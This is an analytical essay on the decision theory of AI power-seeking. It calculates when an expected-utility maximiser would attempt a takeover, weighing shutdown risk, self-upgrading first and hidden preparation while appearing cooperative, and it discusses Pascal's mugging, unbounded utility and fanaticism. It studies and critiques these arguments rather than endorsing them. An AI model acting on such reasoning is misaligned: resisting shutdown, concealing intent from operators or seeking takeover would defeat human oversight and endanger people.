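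The missing probability can be read as the chance that the agent's history ends, which researchers have described as a chance of death. The agent then needs a utility for each history that stops early. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the real chance of death. They propose that it can equally well be read as total ignorance about what happens next. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of sharing out the missing part, and it needs a decision rule for imprecise probabilities. They use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up to 1. Here it equals the lowest expected utility in the set, so their agent chooses the option for which that lowest value is highest.

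The two readings can favour different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between action 1, which brings a reward of 1, and action 2, which brings a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the agent's predictions before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst case is a reward of 1 in every round from then on, because the example allows no lower reward. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it. The pessimistic rule therefore leads the agent to take the action it would avoid if it treated the missing probability as death, because the worst outcome it considers isn't very bad.

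For rewards that are never negative and can be 0, the two readings give the same value, the one AIXI already used. The worst-case value also has the advantage that, under certain conditions, a program can approximate it from below. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that reading the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a principled way to distribute that probability instead.

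Wyeth and Hutter also show that some utility functions have no best course of action. Suppose an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/*t* if it first acts in round *t*. It should act eventually, but waiting one more round is always better, so no plan is optimal. An agent that could always improve its upgrade a little by waiting would also have no optimal plan if delay had no downside. To rule this out, they require utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can change it only slightly.

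## When a small chance of takeover outweighs a safe alternative

Suppose the paperclip machine has settled on a single probability that a takeover attempt would succeed, even if that number is hard to justify. It can then calculate how high the probability must be for an attempt to be better than a safe option.

If *p* is the probability of success, an attempt has an expected utility of *p* × *U*(takeover) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(failure). The machine should make the attempt when this is greater than *U*(safe). Solving for *p* gives the threshold probability:

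$$p^*=\frac{U(\text{safe})-U(\text{failure})}{U(\text{takeover})-U(\text{failure})}$$

If the safe option is worth 1, failure 0 and takeover 1,000,000, then *p*\* is one in a million. The LessWrong commenter's guess of a 5% chance of success is 50,000 times that, so the machine would still choose to try even if the guess were far too high. As the prize grows, the threshold approaches zero, which raises other problems.

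The formula uses only differences between utilities, so "a million" means that takeover improves on failure a million times as much as the safe option does. It doesn't have to mean a million paperclips.

In decision theory, one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. The machine could choose a dominant option without estimating *p*. A takeover attempt doesn't dominate the safe option, because in the states where the attempt would fail, the machine gets 0 by trying and 1 by playing safe. People sometimes say that a prize of this size "dominates" the calculation, but they mean that it outweighs everything else in the sum.

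### What moves the threshold

| Case | *U*(safe) | *U*(failure) | *U*(takeover) | *p*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| Valuable safe option | 100,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| Failure much worse than inaction | 1 | −100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.09 |
| Heavily discounted prize | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Goal almost met already | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Goal almost met, harmless failure | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

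A 5% chance is enough only in the first and last rows. But with a prize of a million, a machine with a 5% chance would be deterred only if the safe option were worth at least 50,000 or failure were worse than about −52,600. A machine that cares only about paperclips wouldn't count being switched off as such a loss, since it would just make no more of them. Failure would have to lead to something it actively dislikes, such as its operators melting down a huge existing stock of paperclips.

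A limited goal makes takeover less valuable instead. The machine in section 1 that gains nothing from paperclips beyond the two-hundredth would need a 50% chance of takeover to give up a certain 100. However, a limited goal gives no protection if the AI loses nothing by trying. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) discusses an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip takes over the world to check and recheck that it has succeeded, and to make spares. Suppose the AI is already 99% sure of its paperclip. It needs a 99% chance of success if a failed attempt would destroy the paperclip, but any chance is enough if failure would leave the AI no worse off.

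A deadline can remove the motive for takeover. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, points out that an AI with five minutes to fetch coffee gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer than that. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, similarly observes that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to improve their play. One reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that people would want an AI to be flexible about deadlines, in case waiting a second longer would get them much better coffee.

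How far ahead the goals of real AI systems will reach is an open question. Grace notes that people plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so developers may have little economic reason to build AI with very long-term goals. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith agrees that there is no strong commercial argument for goals with no time limit, but expects people to want help with tasks such as growing a company over five years. He adds that an AI could acquire a longer-term goal that its designers never intended, for instance by interpreting "harmlessness" to mean avoiding harm even in the distant future.

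Discounting reduces the value of later output more gradually than a deadline does. Suppose each year's output counts for 90% as much as the previous year's. One unit a year forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If takeover would bring the machine one unit a year for a million years, that is also worth about 10, so the threshold against a safe option worth 1 is a 10% chance of takeover.

This works because the prize takes so long to arrive. A takeover that took 20 years and then delivered a million units all at once would still be worth about 122,000 after discounting. If the safe option and the prize are both steady streams that start now and last forever, discounting leaves the threshold unchanged because it shrinks both by the same proportion.

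### When the safe option includes a risk of shutdown

An AI that cooperates with its operators may still lose everything if they later switch it off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a reward *r* in every step it runs. If it cooperates, there is a probability *h* at each step that humans shut it down for good. If it takes over, it pays a one-off cost *C*, goes without one step's reward, and then runs for ever. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. The two policies are worth

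$$V(\text{cooperate})=\frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-h)},\qquad V(\text{take over})=\frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}-C$$

With *r* set to 1, the choice depends on the other three numbers as follows.

| γ | *h* | Value of cooperating | Value of taking over | Takes over if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50.25 | 99 − *C* | *C* is below 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.26 | 9 − *C* | *C* is below 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 − *C* | Never |

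The AI in the last row cooperates even if takeover carries no penalty and humans have a 50% chance of shutting it down at each step. It discounts future rewards so heavily that security from shutdown wouldn't make up for missing one reward.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If we instead assume that a failed attempt ends in shutdown, and set *C* to 0, the patient AI in the first row prefers takeover only if its chance of success is above 50.25/99, or about 51%. The threshold is this high because takeover in this model protects the AI's reward but doesn't increase it, so a successful takeover is only about twice as valuable as cooperation. A 5% chance would be enough only if takeover also increased the reward per step about tenfold.

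Drawing on earlier theorems about power-seeking, Saklakov also claims that a misaligned AI will almost always choose at some point to eliminate the risk of shutdown. The model supports a weaker claim, since even the patient AI will cooperate for ever if it would lose more than 48.75 steps of reward by taking over.

### Trying now or upgrading first

The threshold formula compares one attempt with one safe option, but a maximiser also has to consider other routes to takeover. Suppose that takeover is worth 1,000,000, and that failure and anything that happens in the meantime are worth nothing. An attempt now has a 0.05 chance of success, so it is worth 50,000. Upgrading first would raise the chance of success to 0.5, but the machine has only a 0.8 chance of getting through the upgrade with its goal and opportunity intact. The combined probability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so upgrading first is worth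 400,000 and is the better choice.

A bigger prize wouldn't change this, because it would multiply both values by the same amount. If *k* is the chance of keeping the goal and the opportunity, an immediate attempt is better only when

$$k<\frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{later}}}=\frac{0.05}{0.5}=0.1$$

So a large prize gives the machine a reason to seek takeover, but doesn't determine when it should try. The LessWrong commenter's argument for a takeover attempt is also a reason to delay it, because on the commenter's account the machine would win by vastly improving its intelligence first.

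The next table gives some other routes, all with invented numbers.

| Route | Keeps goal and opportunity | Succeeds if it then tries | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt now | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Upgrade, then attempt | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Wait for a better moment, without upgrading | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Wait for a safer way to upgrade, then upgrade and attempt | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Upgrade, when it brings only a small gain | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.048 |
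| Upgrade, when the goal rarely survives | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Upgrade, with a 90% chance of replacement before it is finished | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

In the last three rows, the machine would do better to attempt a takeover at once. The risk of being replaced makes waiting less attractive, but in this example the probability of replacement has to be above 87.5% before an immediate attempt becomes the better choice. That figure assumes the replacement would have a different goal and that the operators couldn't make the switch in time to stop an immediate attempt.

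The row in which the goal rarely survives an upgrade complicates Salib's argument that AIs will avoid self-improvement. An AI that declines to upgrade for his reasons may have less reason to delay a takeover attempt with its present abilities. Whether it makes the attempt depends on how much it values the safe option.

Delay lowers the value of a takeover to an agent that discounts the future or might be shut down. Saklakov acknowledges that the model leaves out the possibility of waiting for better odds. The patient AI in that model has a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown, so each step of delay multiplies the value of a later takeover by 0.99 × 0.99. An upgrade that raised the overall chance of takeover from 0.05 to 0.4 would be worth making if it took no more than 103 steps. For the AI with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown, the limit is 9 steps. Both limits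 are for an AI that earns no rewards while it prepares, and they would be longer if it did.

A safe option can be good enough to stop a machine from attempting a takeover now, but not from preparing to attempt one later. If the safe option were worth 200,000, the machine would turn down an attempt worth 50,000 but still prefer an upgrade worth 400,000. Its operators would struggle to distinguish it from a machine that was content with the safe option, because both would keep making paperclips for now. The upgrade might reveal the difference. Carlsmith counts attempts at self-improvement among the milder forms of power-seeking, and an AI has to weigh the chance of failing at those too.

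### How likely success has to be

According to Carlsmith, the classic argument that AI will try to take over depends heavily on the assumption that some AIs could do so very easily and in many different ways. If success is nearly certain, the AI only has to prefer takeover to its best alternative, and it hardly matters how bad failure would be. With many methods available, the AI can also avoid any it has been trained to dislike, such as lying. Once the chance of success is well below 100%, both simplifications fail, and the details of the AI's goals and options matter.

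Carlsmith's 2025 essay divides these details into four factors besides the chance of success. Three of them correspond to the utilities in the threshold formula: how good the AI's best alternative is, how much it values the power it would gain, and how much it wants to avoid failure. The fourth is inhibition, or how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do along the way. If an attempt has a cost *c* of this kind whether or not it succeeds, the threshold becomes

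$$p^*=\frac{U(\text{safe})-U(\text{failure})+c}{U(\text{takeover})-U(\text{failure})}$$

Carlsmith illustrates the factors with an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a roughly 50% chance of getting away with it, and she would have to spend her life on the run. Suppose her present life is worth 4 to her, life on the run with the money is worth 10, and getting caught is worth −5. Her threshold is 9/15, or 60%, so she stays honest. If failure were worth 0 instead, her threshold would fall to 40%, and she would steal the money unless her dislike of lying and stealing reduced the value of doing so by more than 1.

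With a million at stake instead of 10, the same kind of inhibition has to be much stronger. It would have to reduce the machine's utility by about 50,000 to stop it from taking a 5% chance at takeover.

The prize may also be smaller than it looks. Carlsmith notes that an AI might damage the world while taking it over, or might need help from other AIs with different goals and have to share the gains. A shared attempt can still be more attractive than a solo one, because allies can improve the odds. If ten AIs with a combined 60% chance of success split the prize equally, each can expect 60,000, more than the 50,000 the machine can expect from trying alone.

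Carlsmith doesn't estimate the chance of success. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI could take over by itself if capabilities rose very quickly, but doesn't think this is obvious. Slightly weaker AIs would already exist by then, and people could have used them to improve computer security and to monitor the newer system.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than that, whatever its goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. It will therefore tempt most maximisers unless their alternatives are already very good or seeking power has very serious downsides. Tarsney leaves open how often an AI would seek power when its chance of success is limited and the consequences of failure are severe.

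Whether a small chance of takeover is enough depends on what we assume about the AI's goals. Suppose takeover has utility 1, the utilities of the safe option and of failure are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and we keep only the cases in which failure is worse than the safe option. For any given utility of failure, the utility of the safe option is equally likely to be anywhere between that value and 1. So *p*\*, the chance of success above which the AI prefers to attempt takeover, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A 5% chance of success would then be enough for only 5% of these agents.

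Real AI systems may have very different goals. Tarsney contrasts agents that are "easy to please", because they find most outcomes nearly as good as the best, with agents that are "hard to please", because they find most outcomes nearly worthless. Suppose a hard-to-please agent values the safe option at 0.001 and failure at 0. Its threshold is 0.1%, so a 5% chance is more than enough. An easy-to-please agent that values them at 0.95 and 0.5 needs a 90% chance. The commenter's maximiser, which wants as many paperclips as possible, is very hard to please.

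### What the AI would give up

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026, *Virginia Law Review*) argue that present law gives AIs a poor alternative to conflict. In their model, humans and moderately powerful, strategically reasoning AIs with conflicting goals are in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting means disempowering or destroying the other side. The resulting conflict harms both sides badly. Defecting is strictly dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for each side whatever the other does, so an AI that knew it was in this game would not need to estimate how likely humans were to attack.

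Whether an AI faces this game depends on how good peace would be for it. Saklakov analyses a similar game, in which humans can trust an AI or shut it down, and the AI can cooperate or fight. Peace can be stable if a trusted AI would do worse by fighting than by cooperating, because neither side then gains by attacking first. If the AI would do better by fighting, humans who realise this will try to shut it down, so peace isn't stable.

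Salib and Goldstein propose to make peace more valuable to AIs by giving them rights to make contracts, hold property and sue when wronged. They argue that AIs without rights have "nothing to lose", so threats of punishment can't deter them. In the formula, the safe option is then worth no more than failure, so *p*\* is 0. If an AI owned property, a court could punish it by taking that property away.

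The premise that AIs without rights have nothing to lose seems too strong. If the operators let the paperclip machine make its 100 paperclips, it has those to lose even without legal rights. Rights also have to be worth a lot to change an AI's choice. With a prize of 1,000,000, increasing the value of the safe option from 1 to 1,000 raises the threshold only to 0.1%. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AIs would use their new rights to become more powerful, and argue that this is less likely than it seems. But an AI seeking a very large prize could also use property to improve its odds in a later takeover attempt.

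However, one commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* guessed that the alternatives to takeover would be worth almost nothing to the AI. They expected AI and human values to have practically no overlap, and doubted that humans could successfully commit to sharing the future with a cooperative AI.

In another comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett emphasised that taking over the world violently has drawbacks. He argued that if powerful agents with different values always had reason to seize power from each other, history would contain far more violent takeover attempts than it does. The rarity of these attempts is some evidence that peaceful alternatives are often better for people. But no single person has much chance of taking over the world, and most people are easier to satisfy than a paperclip maximiser, so we may not be able to infer much about a very capable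 AI from human history.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers a related objection, that an AI might gain more by specialising than by seeking power in general. If an AI can expect to lose more than it gains by disempowering humanity, we shouldn't expect it to try. The paper still takes the case for takeover seriously, partly because developers have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals, which extreme power would help achieve.

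None of these works measures an AI's chance of success. Salib and Goldstein cite a survey in which leading AI researchers gave, on average, about a 19% chance that humans' inability to control future AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. That figure can't be used as *p* in the formula, because it also reflects the researchers' guesses about whether any AI will try to take over. The chance that an attempt succeeds could be higher than 19% if many AIs would never try, or lower if the researchers were also thinking of disasters that involve no deliberate attempt.

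The utilities are assumptions too, as is the 0.8 chance that the machine keeps its goal and opportunity. Some errors in these numbers matter much more than others. If takeover is worth a million times as much as the safe option, the machine will prefer an attempt whether its chance of success is 5% or 0.05%. But its choice between trying now and upgrading first depends on the ratio of its current chance of success to that of a successor that doesn't exist yet.

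## Extremely small probabilities and unbounded utility

A 5% or 1% chance of takeover raises no special problem for decision theory. People insure their homes against smaller risks, and an insurer can check its estimates against records of how often houses burn down. A chance of 10⁻²⁰ is too small to check this way. A machine that had made one attempt every second since the Big Bang, each with that chance of success, would still have less than a 1% chance of having succeeded, so no record could show whether the true figure was 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻³⁰. If failure is worth nothing, takeover must be worth more than 10²⁰ times as much as the safe option before such an attempt is worth making.

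People often confuse the two cases. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 post about a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, criticises how the name has come to mean any argument with a low probability and huge stakes. The LessWrong commenter's 5% is not a mugging in the strict sense, but the claim in section 2 that an AI should improve itself given *any* chance of keeping its goal is much closer to one.

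### The St Petersburg game

In the St Petersburg game, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* flips, the player wins 2ⁿ units of utility, so there is a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible result adds 1 to the expected utility. There are infinitely many possible results, so the total is infinite, and a maximiser would give up a billion paperclips for one play. Yet the player wins 4 units or less in three games out of four. The first 20 results contribute 20 units to the expected utility, and the rest comes from results with a combined probability of about one in a million.

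The original game paid money, so a player could answer that each extra coin matters less than the one before. A game that pays in utility rules out that answer. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a stranger consequence, which involves two separate but identical games. Whatever the first game pays, the player would rather swap the winnings for a play of the second, even though the second can't be better than the first.

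A ceiling on utility makes the game's value finite. If no result could be worth more than 2²⁰ units, or about a million, the game would be worth only 21 units.

### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging needs only one unlikely result that is good or bad enough, whereas the St Petersburg game needs an infinite number of possible results. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation for enormous numbers, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. The next number, 3↑↑↑3, is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

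Yudkowsky worried about an AI that gives simpler hypotheses more weight, as AIXI does. Under the usual version of this rule, a hypothesis's weight halves for every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. Adding another arrow to the number in the threat takes only a few more bits, so it makes the threat vastly larger but only slightly less probable.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story with smaller numbers. His Pascal maximises expected utility, counts utility in happy days of life and sets no limit on it. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day. The mugger promises to return the next day and use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, and Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected value of the offer is therefore 100 happy days, which is more than the money is worth, so he hands over the wallet.

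Earlier in the story, Pascal more sensibly gives the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of returning with ten times the money, but a much lower chance of returning with 2,000 times the money, because he doubts that the mugger has that much. As long as his probability falls at least as fast as the offer grows, no offer can tempt him. His mistake, if he makes one, comes later, when he gives a single probability to the claim that the mugger will keep any promise, however large, which lets the mugger persuade him by promising enough.

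An agent may be in this position even without a mugger or magic. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic but tiny chances that everyday actions will affect it. Similarly, a machine that believes the universe could hold 10³⁰ paperclips might see a 10⁻²⁰ chance of taking over the world, even if no one has promised it anything.

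### When expected utilities do not exist

In the mugging, one improbable outcome outweighs the rest of the sum. De Blanc, whose work on ontological crises appears in section 4, showed that for some agents the sum has no value at all. The proof by de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, concerns an agent that acts, receives an observation, acts again, and so on for ever. It makes four assumptions:

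1. The agent gives some probability above zero to every environment that a computer program could produce.
2. These probabilities don't shrink too wildly. Some program can take the number of any such environment in a list and calculate a positive figure that its probability is sure to equal or exceed. With a simple rule, the figure for the *n*th environment might be 2⁻ⁿ.
3. The agent's utility depends only on what it observes.
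4. Utility has no upper limit, and a program can verify this. For any number, however large, there is some finite series of observations that guarantees at least that much utility.

De Blanc calls the third assumption perhaps the most philosophically questionable. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than the people themselves.

The proof then goes as follows.

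1. By the fourth assumption, a program can search for a series of observations worth at least any given amount. Some of its checks may never finish, so it runs them all side by side.
2. Let *B*(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* computer programs prints before stopping. *B* grows so fast that it overtakes every function a computer can calculate, and does so infinitely often. If some computable function *f* stayed above *B* everywhere, one could write a program that looks up its own place *m* in the list and prints *f*(*m*). *B*(*m*) would then be at least *f*(*m*), which is a contradiction.
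3. For each program that prints a large number, there is an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far and then shows it observations worth at least that number. The environment shows them whatever the agent does.
4. By the second assumption, a computer can work out how fast the probabilities of these environments might shrink. *B* overtakes any such rate. So for infinitely many of the environments, the utility is at least 1 divided by the probability, and probability times utility is at least 1.
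5. A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 never settles on a finite value.

So the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, expected utility is always undefined. More evidence doesn't help, because the environments in step 3 are consistent with all the evidence the agent has.

For such an agent, a 5% chance of takeover is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. It can't rank one upgrade above another, or above no upgrade, because the threshold formula from section 5 works only with finite utilities. The LessWrong commenter is still right that the agent can assign a probability to each outcome, but with unbounded utility those probabilities no longer determine a choice.

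*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) gives a simpler proof for an agent that tries one input to an unknown function and cares about the output. With a computable utility function, this agent has finite expected utilities if and only if the utility function is bounded.

De Blanc considers four ways to avoid the result. The agent could care about something other than its observations, such as how many paperclips really exist. The theorem doesn't directly apply to such agents, though he thinks it may extend to some of them. The agent could also have a utility function that no program can calculate, or consider fewer hypotheses. He suggests that the simplest approach is a bounded utility function, which guarantees that the sums converge.

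Real machines can weigh only a finite number of hypotheses, and a finite sum always has a value. But that value may depend mainly on where the list ends. If each new hypothesis can add a larger term than all the earlier ones together, a machine that stops at a thousand hypotheses may choose differently from one that stops at a thousand and one.

Standard AIXI avoids the problem because its rewards are bounded and it discounts later ones, so their total has a maximum. For versions of AIXI with other utility functions, the continuity that Wyeth and Hutter require means that utility must also be bounded. The agent has only finitely many possible first experiences, so if utility were unbounded, it would still be unbounded after at least one of them. The same would then be true of the second experience and every later one. Along the resulting infinite history, later events could always change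 utility by any amount, which would violate continuity.

### A chain of attractive trades

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every decision rule has a similar difficulty, so replacing expected utility theory would not avoid the problem. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by 10 and lowers the chance of winning by a tenth of one per cent.

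| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 2,994 | 10²⁹⁹⁴ | About 5% |
| 13,809 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ | About one in a million |
| 46,029 | 10⁴⁶⁰²⁹ | About 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 10⁻²¹ |

Every trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. A timid theory permits refusing one of the trades, however much larger the new prize is. On a non-transitive theory, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

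An expected-utility maximiser is timid if its utility has an upper limit and reckless otherwise. The table shows why it is hard to find a natural cutoff between a reasonable probability of 5% and an absurd one of 10⁻²⁰.

Timidity has consequences that are hard to accept, though it seems the obvious choice at first. Suppose a raffle offers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. In a second version, a winning ticket usually saves 10,000 lives, but 1% of the time a fault reduces this to 999. In a third, a winning ticket usually saves 100,000, and the fault reduces this to 998. Each change multiplies the usual benefit by ten and saves only one fewer person when the fault occurs, so it is hard to object to any of them. After 1,000 changes, a winning ticket with the fault saves nobody, and the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. A theory that is timid about these probabilities implies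 that this is not better than the original raffle.

### Arguments about fanaticism

Fanaticism is another name for what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, though the definitions differ slightly. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, asks whether to spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life or on research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. He thinks the research is better, and defends this without assuming that agents should maximise expected value.

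He first argues that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. If people treat 1% as zero, their feeling that a probability of 10⁻²⁰ doesn't matter is weak evidence that it doesn't.

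This weakens one reason for rejecting fanaticism without giving a reason to accept it. Wilkinson's case for accepting it begins with a chain of gambles like the devil's, though he admits that some readers will refuse one of the trades. In his stronger arguments, he claims that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let their judgement of which option is better depend on events they can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. He claims they must also sometimes refuse to rank two options the way they already know they would if they learned more.

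Beckstead and Thomas make a similar argument about distant galaxies. It relies on separability, the principle that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that separability can't be true in general if all that matters is the number of happy lives.

He uses a version of the St Petersburg game, *W*, that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives. Two other games, *X* and *Y*, have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each outcome (1, 3, 7 and so on), so *W* is clearly better than either. By separability, *W* here and an identical *W* in a distant galaxy are then better than *X* here and *Y* there. But an extra coin flip can link the games so that one of *X* and *Y* creates a single life and the other creates one fewer than twice as many as *W*. When *W* creates 4 lives, for example, *X*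 and *Y* create 1 and 7 in some order, for a total of 8, the same as two copies of *W*. The totals match in every case, so neither pair can be better.

Russell shows that the general principles behind both arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism, although narrower versions still support it. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and thinks every consistent view is very strange.

Even if fanaticism is true, it may not favour taking over the world. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under weak assumptions, a reckless agent will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite payoff. Suppose the paperclip machine assigns a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to a theory of physics that would allow endless production, and that testing the theory would use up the resources the machine needs for a takeover. If takeover brings only a finite number of paperclips, the machine will give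 up even a certain takeover to run the test. But controlling the world's resources might also help with the test, so the machine could pursue both.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, treats decision theory as a tool that people can put down when it gives bad results, since they managed without it for most of history. That is reasonable for a person, but Yudkowsky had pointed out that an AI does not read over its code and correct whatever seems unreasonable. If its code makes it maximise an unbounded utility function, it has no separate common sense to fall back on.

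### Ignoring small probabilities

The remaining ways to stop a small chance of takeover from deciding the agent's choice are to change its decision rule, its probabilities or its utilities. To compare them, suppose takeover has a utility of 10³⁰, the safe option 1 and failure 0. If these are the only outcomes, a maximiser with unbounded utility will attempt a takeover whether the chance of success is 5%, one in a million or 10⁻²⁰, because even at 10⁻²⁰ the attempt has an expected utility of 10¹⁰.

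The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes that agents ignore outcomes whose probability is below some cutoff. He calls this Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested the idea in a 1714 letter. With a cutoff of one in 100,000, the machine would still make the 5% attempt but reject the other two. With a cutoff of one in a billion, it would reject only the 10⁻²⁰ attempt.

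Wilkinson reports Monton's argument that maximising expected value gives good results over a long enough series of gambles, but people live only once, and nobody lives long enough for a 10⁻²⁰ chance to come up. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, so the policy could give good results for the world as a whole. This reply is less convincing for a single machine with one chance at takeover, which is closer to Monton's case. But an expected-utility maximiser doesn't need a long run of gambles to justify its choice, because it already ranks single gambles by their expected utility.

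Another argument for a cutoff, from the philosopher Nicholas Smith, is that no agent can calculate probabilities with perfect precision. If an agent may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, it should also be free to ignore outcomes whose probability is within some margin of zero. Wilkinson answers that the same reasoning would add a margin to the new rule, and to each rule after it, until the agent could ignore every outcome.

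Beckstead and Thomas raise a more practical problem. Any outcome becomes improbable if the agent describes it in enough detail. The machine could divide its 5% chance of takeover into 10 million slightly different takeovers, each with a probability of 5 in a billion, and then ignore them all. They suggest ignoring the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes instead. An outcome would then count fully only if the combined chances of doing at least that well and of doing at least that badly both reach the cutoff. The machine could no longer ignore the 5% chance by dividing it more finely.

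The repaired rule still gives odd results near the cutoff. A chance of 10⁸⁰ happy lives that is a trillionth of a percentage point below the cutoff is no better than a chance of one happy life just above it. Above the cutoff, the agent is as reckless as before. If the cutoff is 0.00001, the agent will give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough good.

A cutoff can also make a machine act against its own plans. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a door will open. If it does, the machine can take 10,000 paperclips or make a takeover attempt with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success. Beforehand, the chance of takeover is 1 in a million, so a machine with a cutoff of 1 in 100,000 ignores it. The machine values the chance of 10,000 paperclips at 10 paperclips, and will give up 5 for a lock that prevents it from choosing the attempt. If the door opens, the chance of takeover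 rises to 1 in 1,000, which is above the cutoff, so the machine will give up another 5 to remove the lock. Whether or not the door opens, it ends up worse off than if it had never bought the lock. The machine could avoid this by foreseeing the second trade and planning around its own change of mind. An expected-utility maximiser would not change its mind in this way.

Small risks can add up unnoticed too. If each upgrade has an independent 5-in-a-million chance of destroying the machine's goal, the machine will ignore that risk every time. After 100,000 upgrades, the chance that the goal has been lost is about 39%.

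### Penalising claims of vast influence

An agent could assign probabilities that shrink as fast as the stakes grow, instead of ignoring small ones. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this "leverage penalty" in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, according to the archived Wikipedia article *Pascal's mugging*. The idea is that if one person's choice decides the fate of *N* people, only about one person in *N* can be in that position. So before seeing any evidence, each person should give "I am the one who decides" a probability of at most about 1/*N*. When the mugger adds another arrow to his threat, the probability falls by the same factor by which the threat grows.

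The penalty can also prevent the divergence that de Blanc found. If an agent's hypotheses start with probabilities that add up to 1, and the agent divides each probability by the largest utility possible under that hypothesis, no term in its expected-utility sum can be greater than the original probability. The sum is therefore finite. The new probabilities must violate de Blanc's second assumption, because otherwise his theorem would apply.

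The penalty's effect on the takeover decision depends on whether the machine's estimates already include it. If 5%, one in a million and 10⁻²⁰ are its estimates before the penalty, it has to divide each by 10³⁰. The three attempts are then worth 0.05, 0.000001 and 10⁻²⁰, and the safe option beats them all. If the estimates already account for the penalty and all the evidence, the machine shouldn't apply the penalty again, and it should make all three attempts.

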